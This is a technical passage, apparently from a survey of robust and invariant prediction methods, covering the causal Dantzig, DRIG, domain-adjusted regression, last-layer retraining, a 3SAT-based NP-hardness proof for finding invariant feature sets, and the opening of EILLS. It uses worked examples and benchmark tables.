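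NegDRO approaches these same two answers as κ grows. The difference between the two risks then dominates its objective, and setting the gradient of that difference to zero gives the causal Dantzig's equation.

Like NegDRO, the causal Dantzig can work with only two environments for any number of features, provided that the shifts reach all of them. Instrumental variables regression needs at least as many instruments as features, and the instruments must change the features' means. Rothenhäusler and colleagues demonstrate the difference on three features, two of which are effects of the label. A hidden variable affects the label and the features. The variance of the features' own noise is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, but the means don't change, so instrumental variables regression fails. The true coefficients are (0, 1, 0). With 1,000 examples from each environment, the causal Dantzig's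 estimate was (−0.04, 1.00, 0.03), while pooled least squares would give about (0.25, 0.37, 0.14) even with unlimited data.

### When the difference is nearly singular

Least squares inverts a second-moment matrix, but the causal Dantzig inverts the difference between two, which can be much smaller than either. Suppose there is one feature, with 100 examples per environment and label noise of variance 1 that is independent of the feature. The error in the estimate is the difference between two sample averages of Xε, divided by the difference between two sample variances. If the feature's variances are 1 and 2, the typical error is about 0.17. If they are 1 and 1.1, the numerator is typically about 0.14, and dividing it by the true difference of 0.1 gives an error of about 1.4. The denominator also has a sampling error of about 0.21, so it has the wrong sign in roughly one sample out of three,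 and in some samples it is so close to zero that the estimate is enormous.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues measured this effect in simulations with hidden confounders, where the noise in the second environment was nine times as large as in the first. The table gives the average length of the 95% confidence interval for one coefficient.

| Examples in total | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
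| Two features | 65.79 | 4.11 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Four features | 11,354.75 | 57.27 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Although the shifts were strong, the estimates from 50 examples were useless. The intervals still contained the true coefficient 93% to 96% of the time. Invariant causal prediction assumes no hidden confounders, and its intervals contained the true coefficient only 30% of the time in the two-feature case with 1,000 examples.

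Means are easier to estimate than second moments. In another simulation, an outside variable shifted the mean of one feature. With 20 examples per environment, the mean squared error was 0.46 for the causal Dantzig and 0.07 for instrumental variables. With 100 per environment, both errors were 0.01.

For weak shifts or many features, there is a regularised version that finds the β with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that keep every entry of (Σ_1 − Σ_2)β − (u_1 − u_2) within a chosen tolerance of zero. This is a linear program, so it stays convex even if Σ_1 − Σ_2 has negative eigenvalues. Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose the tolerance by cross-validation and warn that large parts of its range usually give poor estimates.

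### DRIG as least squares in an imagined environment

Solving only for what changes between environments discards most of the information about how well the features predict the label. *Distributional robustness via invariant gradients* (DRIG), which Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed, keeps some of it. The user names a reference environment, numbered 0, and gives the environments weights ω_e that add up to 1. DRIG then minimises

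R_0(v) + γ·Σ_e ω_e(R_e(v) − R_0(v)),

where Σ_e before ω_e denotes a sum over environments. At γ = 0 this is least squares in the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the weighted pool. With two environments, the solution approaches the causal Dantzig's as γ grows.

Write Σ̄ and ū for the weighted averages of the moments. The objective is quadratic in v, and setting its gradient to zero gives the closed form

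v = [Σ_0 + γ(Σ̄ − Σ_0)]⁻¹ [u_0 + γ(ū − u_0)].

Each bracket equals the reference environment's moments plus γ times their shift in the training data, so DRIG is ordinary least squares in a hypothetical environment with a larger shift.

In Example B, take the first environment as the reference, put all the weight on the second, and set γ = 10. In the imagined environment, X1 has variance 11 and the noise in X2 has variance 21. The system is

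11v1 + 11v2 = 11

11v1 + 33v2 = 12,

with the solution (21/22, 1/22), or about (0.95, 0.05). Equal weights with γ = 20 give the same answer. In general, the weight on X2 is 1/(2 + 2γ) when all the weight is on the second environment, so it shrinks steadily towards zero.

In Example A, the same settings produce the environment with s = 110, where the least-squares solution is (1/111, 110/111), or about (0.01, 0.99). This is the right predictor for the shifts that DRIG guards against. The training environments differ in the variance of X1 and in the label noise but not in the noise of X2, so X2 stays an accurate copy of the label however large the variance of X1 and the label noise become. The predictor fails if a new environment intervenes on X2 directly, for instance by setting it to one million.

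### Why the reference must have the smaller moments

Extrapolation works in one direction only. Suppose we make the second environment of Example B the reference and put all the weight on the first. The matrix in the closed form becomes

(2 − γ)·[1, 1; 1, 3].

The imagined environment gives X1 a variance of 2 − γ, which is negative when γ exceeds 2. The objective is then concave and has no minimum. At γ = 10 the linear system still has a solution, about (1.06, −0.06), but this is the maximum of the objective, and gradient descent would diverge.

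The same thing happens in general if Σ̄ − Σ_0 has a negative eigenvalue. Along that eigenvector, the curvature falls linearly in γ and eventually turns negative. The objective is convex at every strength only if the reference environment's second moments are no larger than the weighted average in any direction. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) correspondingly recommends using the distribution with the smallest covariance as the reference.

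Shen and colleagues' latest version replaces R_0(v) with the lowest environment risk at v, so it doesn't require a named reference. If one environment has the smallest second moments for the features and label together, it has the lowest risk for every predictor, and the two versions agree. The new objective can also be convex when several environments have similarly small moments and none dominates the others. For γ ≥ 1, it is the maximum of several quadratics, one for each candidate reference, so it is convex if each quadratic is convex.

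With finite data, the ordering must also hold for the sample moments, which is harder with many features. In the earlier example of 100 features with identical distributions in two environments and 10,000 examples from each, the true objective is convex for every γ. But with all the weight on the second environment, sampling error makes the sample objective non-convex once γ reaches about 4. The closed form guarantees that DRIG can solve its equations, but a user who wants a large γ should still check the eigenvalues.

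### What second moments add to the guarantee

DRIG's robustness theorem has the same form as the one for anchor regression. Let S_e be the second-moment matrix of the shifts in environment e, with all means measured from the reference environment's, and let S̄ be the weighted average. Shen and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all random shifts δ with

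E[δδᵀ] ⪯ S_0 + γ(S̄ − S_0).

Here γ multiplies the shifts in both means and variances. Anchor regression multiplies only the shifts in means and keeps the variances at their training average. If the environments differ only in their means, the two methods coincide.

An example from Shen and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The label is Y = 2X + noise, and the noise has covariance 0.5 with X because of a hidden variable. X has variance 1 in the reference environment, and the second environment adds to X a shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The two environments have equal weights. The risks below follow from this model for three sizes of test shift in X, where size is the average squared shift.

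| Method | Coefficient | No shift | 3.125 | 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal coefficient | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DRIG's guarantee at γ = 5 extends to shifts of size 3.125, and DRIG has the lowest risk in the table at that size. Anchor regression gains less because most of the training shift is in the variance. If the test shift is small, protection against larger shifts is unnecessary and raises the risk of both methods.

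Shen and colleagues also tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in single human cells. They predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, using 11,485 unperturbed cells as the reference and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. They tested on the 50 environments, out of hundreds with interventions on other genes, where least squares fitted to the reference data did worst. DRIG's worst-case error fell as γ increased, levelled off beyond about 5, and was generally lower than that of anchor regression. Choosing the test environments this way exaggerates DRIG's advantage over least squares but affects the comparison with anchor regression less. The comparison on stock returns two sections below also includes these methods.

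An adaptive version, DRIG-A, uses a small labelled sample from the target environment to adjust how strongly it protects against shifts in different directions. On the gene data, it beat the methods that used only training data and was more stable than least squares fitted to the small sample alone. IRM addresses a different problem, since it has no data from the target environment.

### Label noise or hidden causes

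IRM assumes only that the average label given the invariant features is the same in every environment, so the label noise can still vary, as in Example A. The causal Dantzig instead assumes that the covariance between the features and the label noise is the same in every environment, though it can be nonzero.

The table shows when the predictor built on the label's direct causes satisfies each requirement, assuming that all changes in noise are independent of each other and leave the label noise with mean zero.

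| Situation | IRM's requirement | Causal Dantzig's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the features' own noise changes | Holds | Holds |
| Label noise changes, no feature is an effect of the label | Holds | Holds |
| Label noise changes, some feature is an effect of the label | Holds | Fails |
| Hidden variable affects the label and its causes, features' noise changes | Fails in general | Holds |

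The three-feature example from the causal Dantzig paper falls in the last row. Regressing the label on its one observed cause gives a coefficient of 3/2 in the first environment and 6/5 in the second, so that cause does not meet IRM's requirement for an invariant feature. Shen and colleagues say this requirement fails whenever there is an intervention on the label. But their argument relies on a change in the label's mean. In Example A only the variance changes, so (1, 0) remains invariant.

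DRIG at a finite γ assumes less than either, because its theorem allows shifts in the label and in hidden variables. It still requires the linear causal model and a suitable reference environment, and it guarantees only a low worst-case risk over a particular set of shifts. Its solution need not be causal or invariant.

The training data may not show which assumption is right. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the causal Dantzig still works when the features contain measurement error, as long as the error has the same distribution in every environment. The label in Example A could be an exact copy of an unobserved feature T, where T = X1 + noise of variance s, and X2 could be a measurement of T with an error of variance 1. The joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y would be the same as before. But in this version the environments shift only the features, (0, 1) is the answer the causal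 Dantzig is meant to find, and a large shift in T would cause large errors in the predictor (1, 0). Since both versions produce identical data, we cannot choose between the two predictors using data from these environments, however much we collect.

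## Domain-adjusted regression: a convex loss on whitened features

Anchor regression, the causal Dantzig and DRIG take the features as given. For photographs or text, a neural network has to produce the features first, and no linear method can make up for information they lack. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) found that the features from ordinary ERM training are often good enough, and proposed domain-adjusted regression (DARE), a convex method for fitting a linear predictor to them.

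### Retraining only the last layer

A network can fail in a new environment because its features are uninformative there, or because its last layer, a linear classifier, gives good features the wrong weights. To tell these apart, Rosenfeld and colleagues used image data sets from DomainBed, a benchmark in which each data set covers several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They set one environment aside for testing and trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM on the rest. Then they froze the network and refitted only its last layer, including labelled examples from the test environment, and measured accuracy on different examples. They call this "cheating" because nobody would have those labelled examples in practice.

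The refitted last layer beat the best ERM results by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to the ideal of a whole network trained on all the environments, including the test one, and sometimes beat it, though it fell about 5 points short on a few environments. Refitting the last layer of a generic pretrained network, without the ERM training, often still beat the ERM baseline, but usually by less. On DomainNet, the largest data set, the pretrained features were clearly not good enough.

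This shows that a good linear predictor exists on the frozen features, but not that one can find it from the training environments alone. In Examples A and B, the two features are sufficient, and least squares would find (1, 0) given labelled data from an environment where X2 is pure noise, but the problem is to find it without such data.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, the deep feature reweighting mentioned in the section on subspace recovery, refits the last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of particular identities.

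| Data set | ERM | Last layer retrained | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

In a more extreme test, they trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds even though it mostly relied on the background.

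*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found that last-layer retraining doesn't improve on ERM when the held-out set has the same group proportions as the training set. Retraining helps mainly because the new data are better balanced, and DARE has no such data.

Later work has also found cases where the last-layer features are insufficient. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted linear classifiers to earlier layers of frozen networks, using labelled data from the test distribution. For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and by 6.3 points on a version of CelebA with several spurious attributes. For vision transformers, the differences were between −0.2 and 1.3 points. So the last layer of a ResNet can lose useful information that earlier layers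 contain. This is a problem for the claim that ERM's final features suffice, but less so for DARE, which could use an earlier layer and stay convex.

In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained networks to copy the features of CLIP and other robust pretrained models, using only images from the training distribution. The copies did about as well as the originals on that distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard and pretrained models. They did worse still on DomainNet. Features that look right on the training environments can therefore still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers attribute this to neurons picking up background features while learning useful ones, even when the background features have no correlation with the label.

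That fits what *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* found when it examined individual neurons on the skin-lesion images. Refitting set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those of neurons that responded only to coloured patches. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. As with ISR, no linear step can separate the two responses.

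The same limit appears in text. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), a language model trained on low-diversity data barely improved after its last layer was retrained on diverse data. But features learned from diverse data gave perfect performance even with a last layer trained on low-diversity data. Whether ERM's features suffice evidently depends on the network's training data.

### The DARE objective

IRM looks for features that have the same relation to the label everywhere, and discards the rest. DARE instead treats each environment as a different transformation of a common set of hidden features, and tries to undo the transformation. Write μ_e and C_e for the mean and covariance matrix of the frozen features in environment e. (When the means are zero, C_e is the second-moment matrix Σ_e.) *Whitening* replaces the features X with

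C_e^(−1/2)(X − μ_e),

which have mean zero and identity covariance. With a single feature, this subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

For regression, DARE chooses one vector β for all environments:

minimise over β the sum over e of  E_e[(βᵀC_e^(−1/2)(X − μ_e) − Y)²]

subject to  βᵀC_e^(−1/2)μ_e = 0 for every e.

The predictor can't subtract the test environment's mean because that mean is unknown. The constraint therefore ensures that the training predictions would have been the same without subtracting the means. For classification, the logistic loss replaces the squared error, and the constraint requires the predictor to give every class the same probability at each environment's mean.

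The test covariance is also unknown, so DARE uses a guess for the test whitening matrix, C̄^(−1/2), and predicts βᵀC̄^(−1/2)x. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the average of the training environments' whitening matrices as this guess.

The problem is convex because the whitening matrices are fixed before fitting. Squared error and logistic loss are then convex in β, and the constraints are linear equations. The constraints are linear even for classification, because class probabilities are equal exactly when the class scores are equal. The published implementation replaces the constraints with a penalty of strength λ, which is also convex. If every environment has the same covariance and the label has mean zero in each, the penalised regression is equivalent to anchor regression.

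IRMv1, by contrast, is non-convex even on frozen features. But DARE's convexity, like ISR's, applies only to the last layer. Training the network is still non-convex, and a different run would give DARE different features.

### One feature at two scales

Suppose a hidden feature ε has mean zero and variance 1, and Y = ε + noise. In the first training environment X = ε, and in the second X = 3ε, perhaps because the measuring instrument is different. Then Σ_e is 1 in the first environment and 9 in the second, and u_e is 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

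The best slope on X is 1 in the first environment and 1/3 in the second. IRMv1's penalty is zero when v² = v in the first and 9v² = 3v in the second, and only v = 0 satisfies both. IRM therefore discards a feature that predicts the label well in both environments. Pooled least squares gives (1 + 3)/(1 + 9) = 0.4. DARE divides X by 1 in the first environment and by 3 in the second, which recovers ε exactly, and finds the true coefficient, β = 1.

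To predict in a new environment, DARE still needs that environment's scale. If the guess is 2 and the true scale is 4, DARE computes 4ε/2 = 2ε instead of ε. The excess error, meaning the mean squared error above that of the best possible predictor, is then the average of (2ε − ε)², which is 1, the same as for always predicting zero. The table gives the excess error for several test scales.

| Predictor | Slope on X | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
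|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| DARE, guessed scale 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| DARE, averaged whitening | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 | 2.78 |
| DARE, true scale known | 1/scale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a fixed guess, DARE reduces to a fixed slope on X, and in this example the slope isn't particularly good. Averaging the whitening factors 1 and 1/3 gives 2/3, which amounts to guessing a scale of 1.5. At scale 3, one of the training environments, that slope does no better than predicting zero. Pooled least squares is much safer here because it minimises the error over both scales directly.

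DARE has an advantage when unlabelled examples from the test environment are available, because estimating a covariance needs no labels. In that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend dropping the constraint and using the estimated test covariance instead of a guess. They prove that the excess error then shrinks with more training and test examples, but their bound requires on the order of d² examples of each, where d is the number of features. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, d² is about 4.2 million. In their experiments, this version did not beat methods designed for unlabelled test data, and they suggest this may be because they had far fewer than d² examples.

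### What whitening has to recover

The theory assumes that Y = β*ᵀε + noise, where ε is a vector of hidden features and β* is the same in every environment. In environment e, the learner observes X = A_e ε for some matrix A_e. The hidden features have identity covariance and a mean b_e that may vary across environments, so the covariance of X in environment e is A_e A_eᵀ.

This covariance does not determine A_e, because rotating the hidden features before applying A_e changes which of them predicts the label but leaves the covariance of X the same. The singular value decomposition A_e = U_e S_e V_eᵀ breaks A_e into a rotation or reflection V_eᵀ, a stretch S_e along the axes, and a second rotation or reflection U_e. Rosenfeld and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that V_e is the same in every environment. One can then choose coordinates in which V_e is the identity, and get U_e from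 the eigenvectors of the covariance and S_e from its eigenvalues.

But eigenvectors have no fixed order or sign, so this reading isn't unique. Suppose only the first of two hidden features predicts the label, with coefficient 1, and the second environment swaps the two observed features. The assumption holds, because U_e can be a swap. But both covariances are the identity matrix, so whitening changes nothing. DARE's fit is the average of the two environments' coefficient vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is (1/2, 1/2). The method therefore also needs some way to match the hidden features across environments. If A_e only stretches each feature by a positive factor, as in the example with one feature, the hidden features already match.

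For data with mean zero, the model has a consequence that a user can check before fitting anything. If A_e is invertible, then Σ_e = A_e A_eᵀ and u_e = E_e[XY] = A_e β*, so

u_eᵀΣ_e⁻¹u_e = β*ᵀA_eᵀ(A_e A_eᵀ)⁻¹A_e β* = β*ᵀβ*.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on e. The left-hand side is the part of the label's variance that least squares explains within environment e, so this part must be equal in all environments. In the one-feature example it is 1²/1 = 1 and 3²/9 = 1. In Example B it is

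(1, 2)·(1/2, 1/2) = 1.5 in the first environment and (2, 3)·(3/4, 1/4) = 2.25 in the second,

so no choice of hidden features fits DARE's model. Example A fails by more, with 19.1 against 39.0. Passing the check proves little, since the swapped features pass it too. With finite samples, the values will also differ somewhat by chance.

We can still run DARE on both examples. The means are zero, so the constraint has no effect. With averaged whitening, the final coefficients on X1 and X2 are about (0.07, 0.96) in Example A and (0.67, 0.36) in Example B. The convex problem can be solved exactly in both cases, but the solution relies on X2 about as much as ERM does.

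### The closed form and the worst case

When the model does hold and whitening recovers the hidden features, the regression has a closed form. Whitened features have identity covariance, so a vector β has an expected squared error of ‖β − β*‖² plus a constant. The constraint becomes βᵀb_e = 0 for every e. DARE therefore returns the closest vector to β* that satisfies the constraint, which is Πβ*, where Π is the projection onto the subspace perpendicular to every mean b_e. If β* = (1, 1) and the two environments have hidden means (0, 0) and (0, 2), the solution is (1, 0).

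For logistic regression with Gaussian ε, the solution is αΠβ* for some α ∈ (0, 1]. The discarded directions act as extra noise in the label, so α shrinks the coefficients to make the classifier less confident.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then bound how badly this predictor can do in a new environment. Write Δ for the error in the guessed covariance, scaled so that a correct guess gives Δ = 0. With one feature, Δ is the true scale divided by the guessed scale, minus 1. The theorem allows any test environment that meets three conditions:

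- The length of Δ's effect from the directions DARE keeps into those it removes is at most B‖Πβ*‖, for a fixed number B.
- Within the directions DARE keeps, the true coefficients combined with the guessed covariance have a lower excess error than predicting zero.
- The hidden mean has length at most ρ.

In the one-feature example, the second condition requires the true scale to be less than twice the guess, so a true scale of 4 with a guess of 2 is exactly on the boundary. The test environment may differ from training by any amount in the directions that DARE removes.

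The theorem gives the worst-case excess error as

(1 + ρ²)(‖β*‖² + 2B·‖Πβ*‖·‖β* − Πβ*‖)

and states that DARE is *minimax*, meaning that no other linear predictor has a lower worst case. But the zero predictor has an excess error of ‖β*‖² + (β*ᵀb)², where b is the hidden test mean, and this is never more than (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖². If B = 0, DARE and the zero predictor have the same worst case. If B is positive and β* has both a kept and a removed part, the zero predictor's worst case is strictly lower, which contradicts the theorem. The proof misses this because it treats the term with B as the same for every predictor, when it vanishes for the zero predictor.

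So the minimax claim requires B = 0, which holds in some natural cases, such as when all environments share a set of unchanged features. Even then, the claim gives no reason to prefer DARE to predicting nothing. The reason to prefer DARE is that its excess error can be far below the worst case in test environments where the guessed covariance is reasonably good.

### How many environments DARE needs

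A second theorem concerns the number of training environments, E. It assumes that the hidden means b_e are random Gaussian vectors that vary in some directions and are always zero in the others. The rank of their covariance matrix, K, is the number of directions in which they vary. Once E reaches that rank, the training means span all of these directions with probability one, and DARE removes exactly these directions.

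This is one environment fewer than ISR-Mean needs, because DARE constrains the means themselves and ISR-Mean uses only the differences between them. However, if a hidden feature has the same non-zero mean in every environment, DARE's constraint penalises it as if it were unstable, while ISR-Mean keeps it. And if there are at least as many environments as features, with means in general position, the only vector perpendicular to all the means is β = 0, though Rosenfeld and colleagues consider so many environments unrealistic.

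For smaller E, the theorem is meant to show that the risk approaches its limit gradually, where earlier results on invariant prediction had shown only a threshold. Write k for the largest eigenvalue of K, and g for the smallest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. The *effective rank* r is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by k, and it is small when most of the variation lies along a few directions. If E is at least r, the extra risk is, with high probability, at most of order

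(k/g)·√(r/E),

plus terms that depend on the probability.

This bound is almost uninformative for the values of E it is meant to cover. With d features and at least one direction in which the means do not vary, the d − 1 gaps between eigenvalues add up to k, so k/g is at least d − 1. Since r is at least 1 and E is below d − 1, the bound is always above √(d − 1). The proof uses it to bound the distance between two projection matrices, which is at most 1 anyway. If two or more directions have no variation, g is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the risk falls gradually when the effective rank is small, though it may well do so.

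### Benchmark results in 2022

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared DARE with other ways of fitting the last layer, all on the same frozen ERM features. Reweighted ERM adjusts for the different sizes of the environments. The table shows average accuracy (%) over test environments, calculated from their per-environment results. Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

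| Data set | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | Reweighted ERM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

DARE is clearly best on Office-Home, where it leads in all four environments. On DomainNet it beats ERM by 2.3 points, but reweighting alone accounts for 1.8 of those points. On VLCS it has the highest accuracy in only one of the four environments. In another, LabelMe, its accuracy is the lowest of the five methods, 62.5% against 66.1% for ERM.

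These gains are small compared with the 10 to 15 points from adding labelled test data. The baselines in the two experiments differ somewhat, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but DARE evidently achieves only a fraction of the improvement the features allow. One possible reason is that it fits the last layer on the same data that trained the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data in this way lowers accuracy even when the groups are balanced. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% with reused training data and 88.3% with held-out data.

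Whitening had the intended effect on the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate classifier in each environment and measured how closely the classifiers' weight vectors aligned, with 1 meaning identical directions. On VLCS, this similarity was 0.20 to 0.44 without whitening and 0.59 to 0.72 with it. That was the largest rise on any of the three data sets they report, yet VLCS is where DARE failed to improve accuracy. Aligning the classifiers across environments is evidently not enough if the resulting predictor doesn't suit the test environment.

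The guessed whitening matrix was usually close to the one computed from test data. The squared error, relative to the size of the test-data matrix, was below 0.1 for 11 of 12 test environments and 0.22 for the sketches in PACS. Both matrices came from noisy covariance estimates, because there were often fewer examples than features. To stabilize them, the implementation mixes each covariance with a small multiple of the identity matrix, so the whitening is only approximate even in training.

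Removing either the whitening step or the constraint on the means lowered accuracy in almost all cases. The penalty strength hardly mattered once λ reached 1, which is a practical benefit of a convex problem whose constraint is easy to satisfy. In contrast, IRM's accuracy on the same features tended to fall as λ grew, which suggests that its advantage over ERM came mostly from giving the environments equal weight. IRM also needed an extra linear layer, and it often diverged until Rosenfeld and colleagues lowered the learning rate for every method.

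These experiments used a ResNet-50, and pretrained features have improved much since then. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by pooled ERM on frozen features from a large CLIP model averages 98.6% over four environments, and the paper's own method, DI-ERM, also averages 98.6%. On features from a mid-sized DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, DI-ERM raises the average from 91.3% to 94.0%. A better way of fitting the last layer can therefore still help, but the strongest features in that comparison left almost no error to remove.

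## A hardness proof, and a convex method for favourable covariances

ISR, the causal Dantzig, DRIG and DARE are easy to compute, but each relies on a specific assumption about how means or covariances change between environments. Gu and colleagues study one version of the problem, choosing which observed features to use, and prove that no equally fast algorithm can solve it without such an assumption unless P = NP. They also propose a convex method for data with favourable covariances, and it returns (1, 0) on both Example A and Example B.

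### Is any set of features invariant?

Suppose we know the exact moments Σ_1, u_1, Σ_2 and u_2 of two environments. For any set S of features, we can regress the label on S in environment e by solving Σ_e v = u_e with only the rows and columns in S. The set S is *invariant* if both environments give the same coefficients. Gu and colleagues ask whether any invariant set has a nonzero coefficient.

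Examples A and B each have three sets to check, and only the set {X1} has the same coefficients in both environments, so the answer is yes for both examples.

Checking one set of features means solving two small linear systems, but d features have 2^d − 1 non-empty sets, which is about a million for 20 features and about 10¹⁵ for 50. The problem is NP-hard even with only two environments, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even when the moments are known exactly, so collecting more examples would not help.

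### Turning a logic puzzle into two regressions

The proof is a *reduction*. It translates any instance of a known NP-hard problem, in polynomial time, into a pair of environments for which the question about invariant sets has the same yes-or-no answer. A fast algorithm for invariant sets would therefore solve the NP-hard problem quickly too.

The old problem is 3SAT. A formula has k clauses, and each clause lists three conditions, such as "v1 is true, or v2 is false, or v5 is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

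The three conditions in a clause can be true or false in eight combinations, seven of which satisfy the clause. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each of these seven combinations in every clause and add one extra feature at the end, so k clauses give d = 7k + 1 features. Choosing a feature represents satisfying its clause with that combination. Two choices conflict if they belong to the same clause, or if one makes a variable true and the other makes it false.

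In the first environment, Σ_1 is the identity matrix and every entry of u_1 is 1. Regressing on any set S therefore gives each feature in S a coefficient of 1. So S is invariant only if coefficients of 1 also solve the second environment's equations, which means each row of Σ_2, summed over the features in S, must equal the matching entry of u_2.

The second environment has these moments:

- Every diagonal entry of Σ_2 is 5d.
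- Two choice features have a cross-moment of 1 if they conflict and 0 if they don't.
- The extra feature has a cross-moment of ½ with every choice feature.
- The entry of u_2 is 5d + ½ for each choice feature and 5d + k/2 for the extra one.

(If a clause mentions the same variable twice, a choice can contradict itself, and its diagonal entry is then 5d + 1.)

Suppose S is invariant. Without the extra feature, each row sum would be a whole number, but the target is 5d + ½, so S must contain the extra feature. The extra feature's row sums to 5d plus ½ for each choice feature in S, and its target is 5d + k/2, so S contains exactly k choice features. In the row of a choice feature, the 5d and the ½ already reach the target, and a conflict would push the sum above it. The k choices are therefore free of conflicts. No two come from the same clause, so there is one per clause, and together they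 describe an assignment that satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment gives an invariant set.

With a single clause, d is 8, the diagonal entries are 40, and every entry of u_2 is 40.5. A choice feature together with the extra one gives the required row sum of 40 + ½. A choice feature alone has a coefficient of 40.5/40 = 1.0125, compared with 1 in the first environment. Two choice features plus the extra one give a row sum of 41.5, which is too large. There are exactly seven invariant sets, one for each way of satisfying the clause.

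### Unique and approximate solutions

Gu and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even when at most one invariant set exists, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the data having many invariant sets or on the right one being unidentifiable. Their translation matches satisfying assignments and invariant sets one to one, so a formula with a single satisfying assignment becomes a pair of environments with a single invariant set. Valiant and Vazirani's 1985 technique can reduce a general formula to this case by adding random constraints, each requiring an even number of the variables in a random group to be true. If the formula has any solutions, each attempt leaves exactly one with a probability of order 1/n, where n is the number of variables, so enough attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The random step makes the conclusion slightly weaker, since a fast algorithm for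 this case would solve every problem in NP quickly with high probability instead of with certainty.

Allowing approximate answers doesn't help much either. Suppose an algorithm only has to return coefficients whose predictions differ from those of some invariant set by a mean squared difference below 1/(20d) of the label's mean square, summed over the two environments. In the constructed data, the correct coefficients are all 0 or 1, and with an error this small, each returned coefficient is off by less than ½. Rounding then recovers the exact set, which gives the solution to the 3SAT formula.

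A tolerance of 1/(20d) is strict, at only 0.05% for 100 features. A more elaborate construction raises the tolerance to the order of d^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, so it can shrink arbitrarily slowly as d grows. Gu and colleagues leave open whether the problem remains hard at a tolerance that doesn't shrink with d.

They also prove that several extra conditions leave the problem NP-hard:

- Each feature is correlated with only a bounded number of others.
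- All variables are Gaussian, and the variance of the regression errors must match across environments as well as the coefficients.
- Every set that is not invariant misses by a clear margin, again of order d^(−ε).

### What the theorem covers

The theorem shows that, in the worst case, no fast algorithm succeeds on every pair of environments. The pairs in the proof encode logic puzzles, and data from hospitals or photographs may be much easier. The theorem therefore doesn't show that IRMv1 fails on a typical data set. Evidence for that has to come from IRMv1's landscape and from experiments.

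The theorem also does not directly cover learned representations. The proof concerns keeping or dropping each observed feature, whereas IRM may also combine features. For linear predictors, IRM's condition is vᵀΣ_e v = vᵀu_e, which describes one ellipsoid through the origin per environment. In the constructed data with two or more clauses, u_1 and u_2 point in different directions and there are at least 15 features, so the two ellipsoids intersect in a surface through the origin. Non-zero predictors that meet the condition therefore always exist there, whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the existence question that is hard for feature selection is trivial for linear representations. The theorem does not address how hard it is to find the predictor with the lowest risk among those that meet the condition.

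The causal Dantzig needs only one linear system, but this doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because its assumption about the label noise gives one valid equation for every feature. An invariant set guarantees equations only for the features inside it, and nobody knows in advance which those are. In the constructed data, the equations for the other features are false.

### EILLS: efficient with data, but not with time

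Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, proposed the estimator EILLS, which the first section mentioned without its name. It minimises

Σ_e R_e(v) + γ·Σ_j 1{v_j ≠ 0}·Σ_e (E_e[(Y − vᵀX)X_j])².

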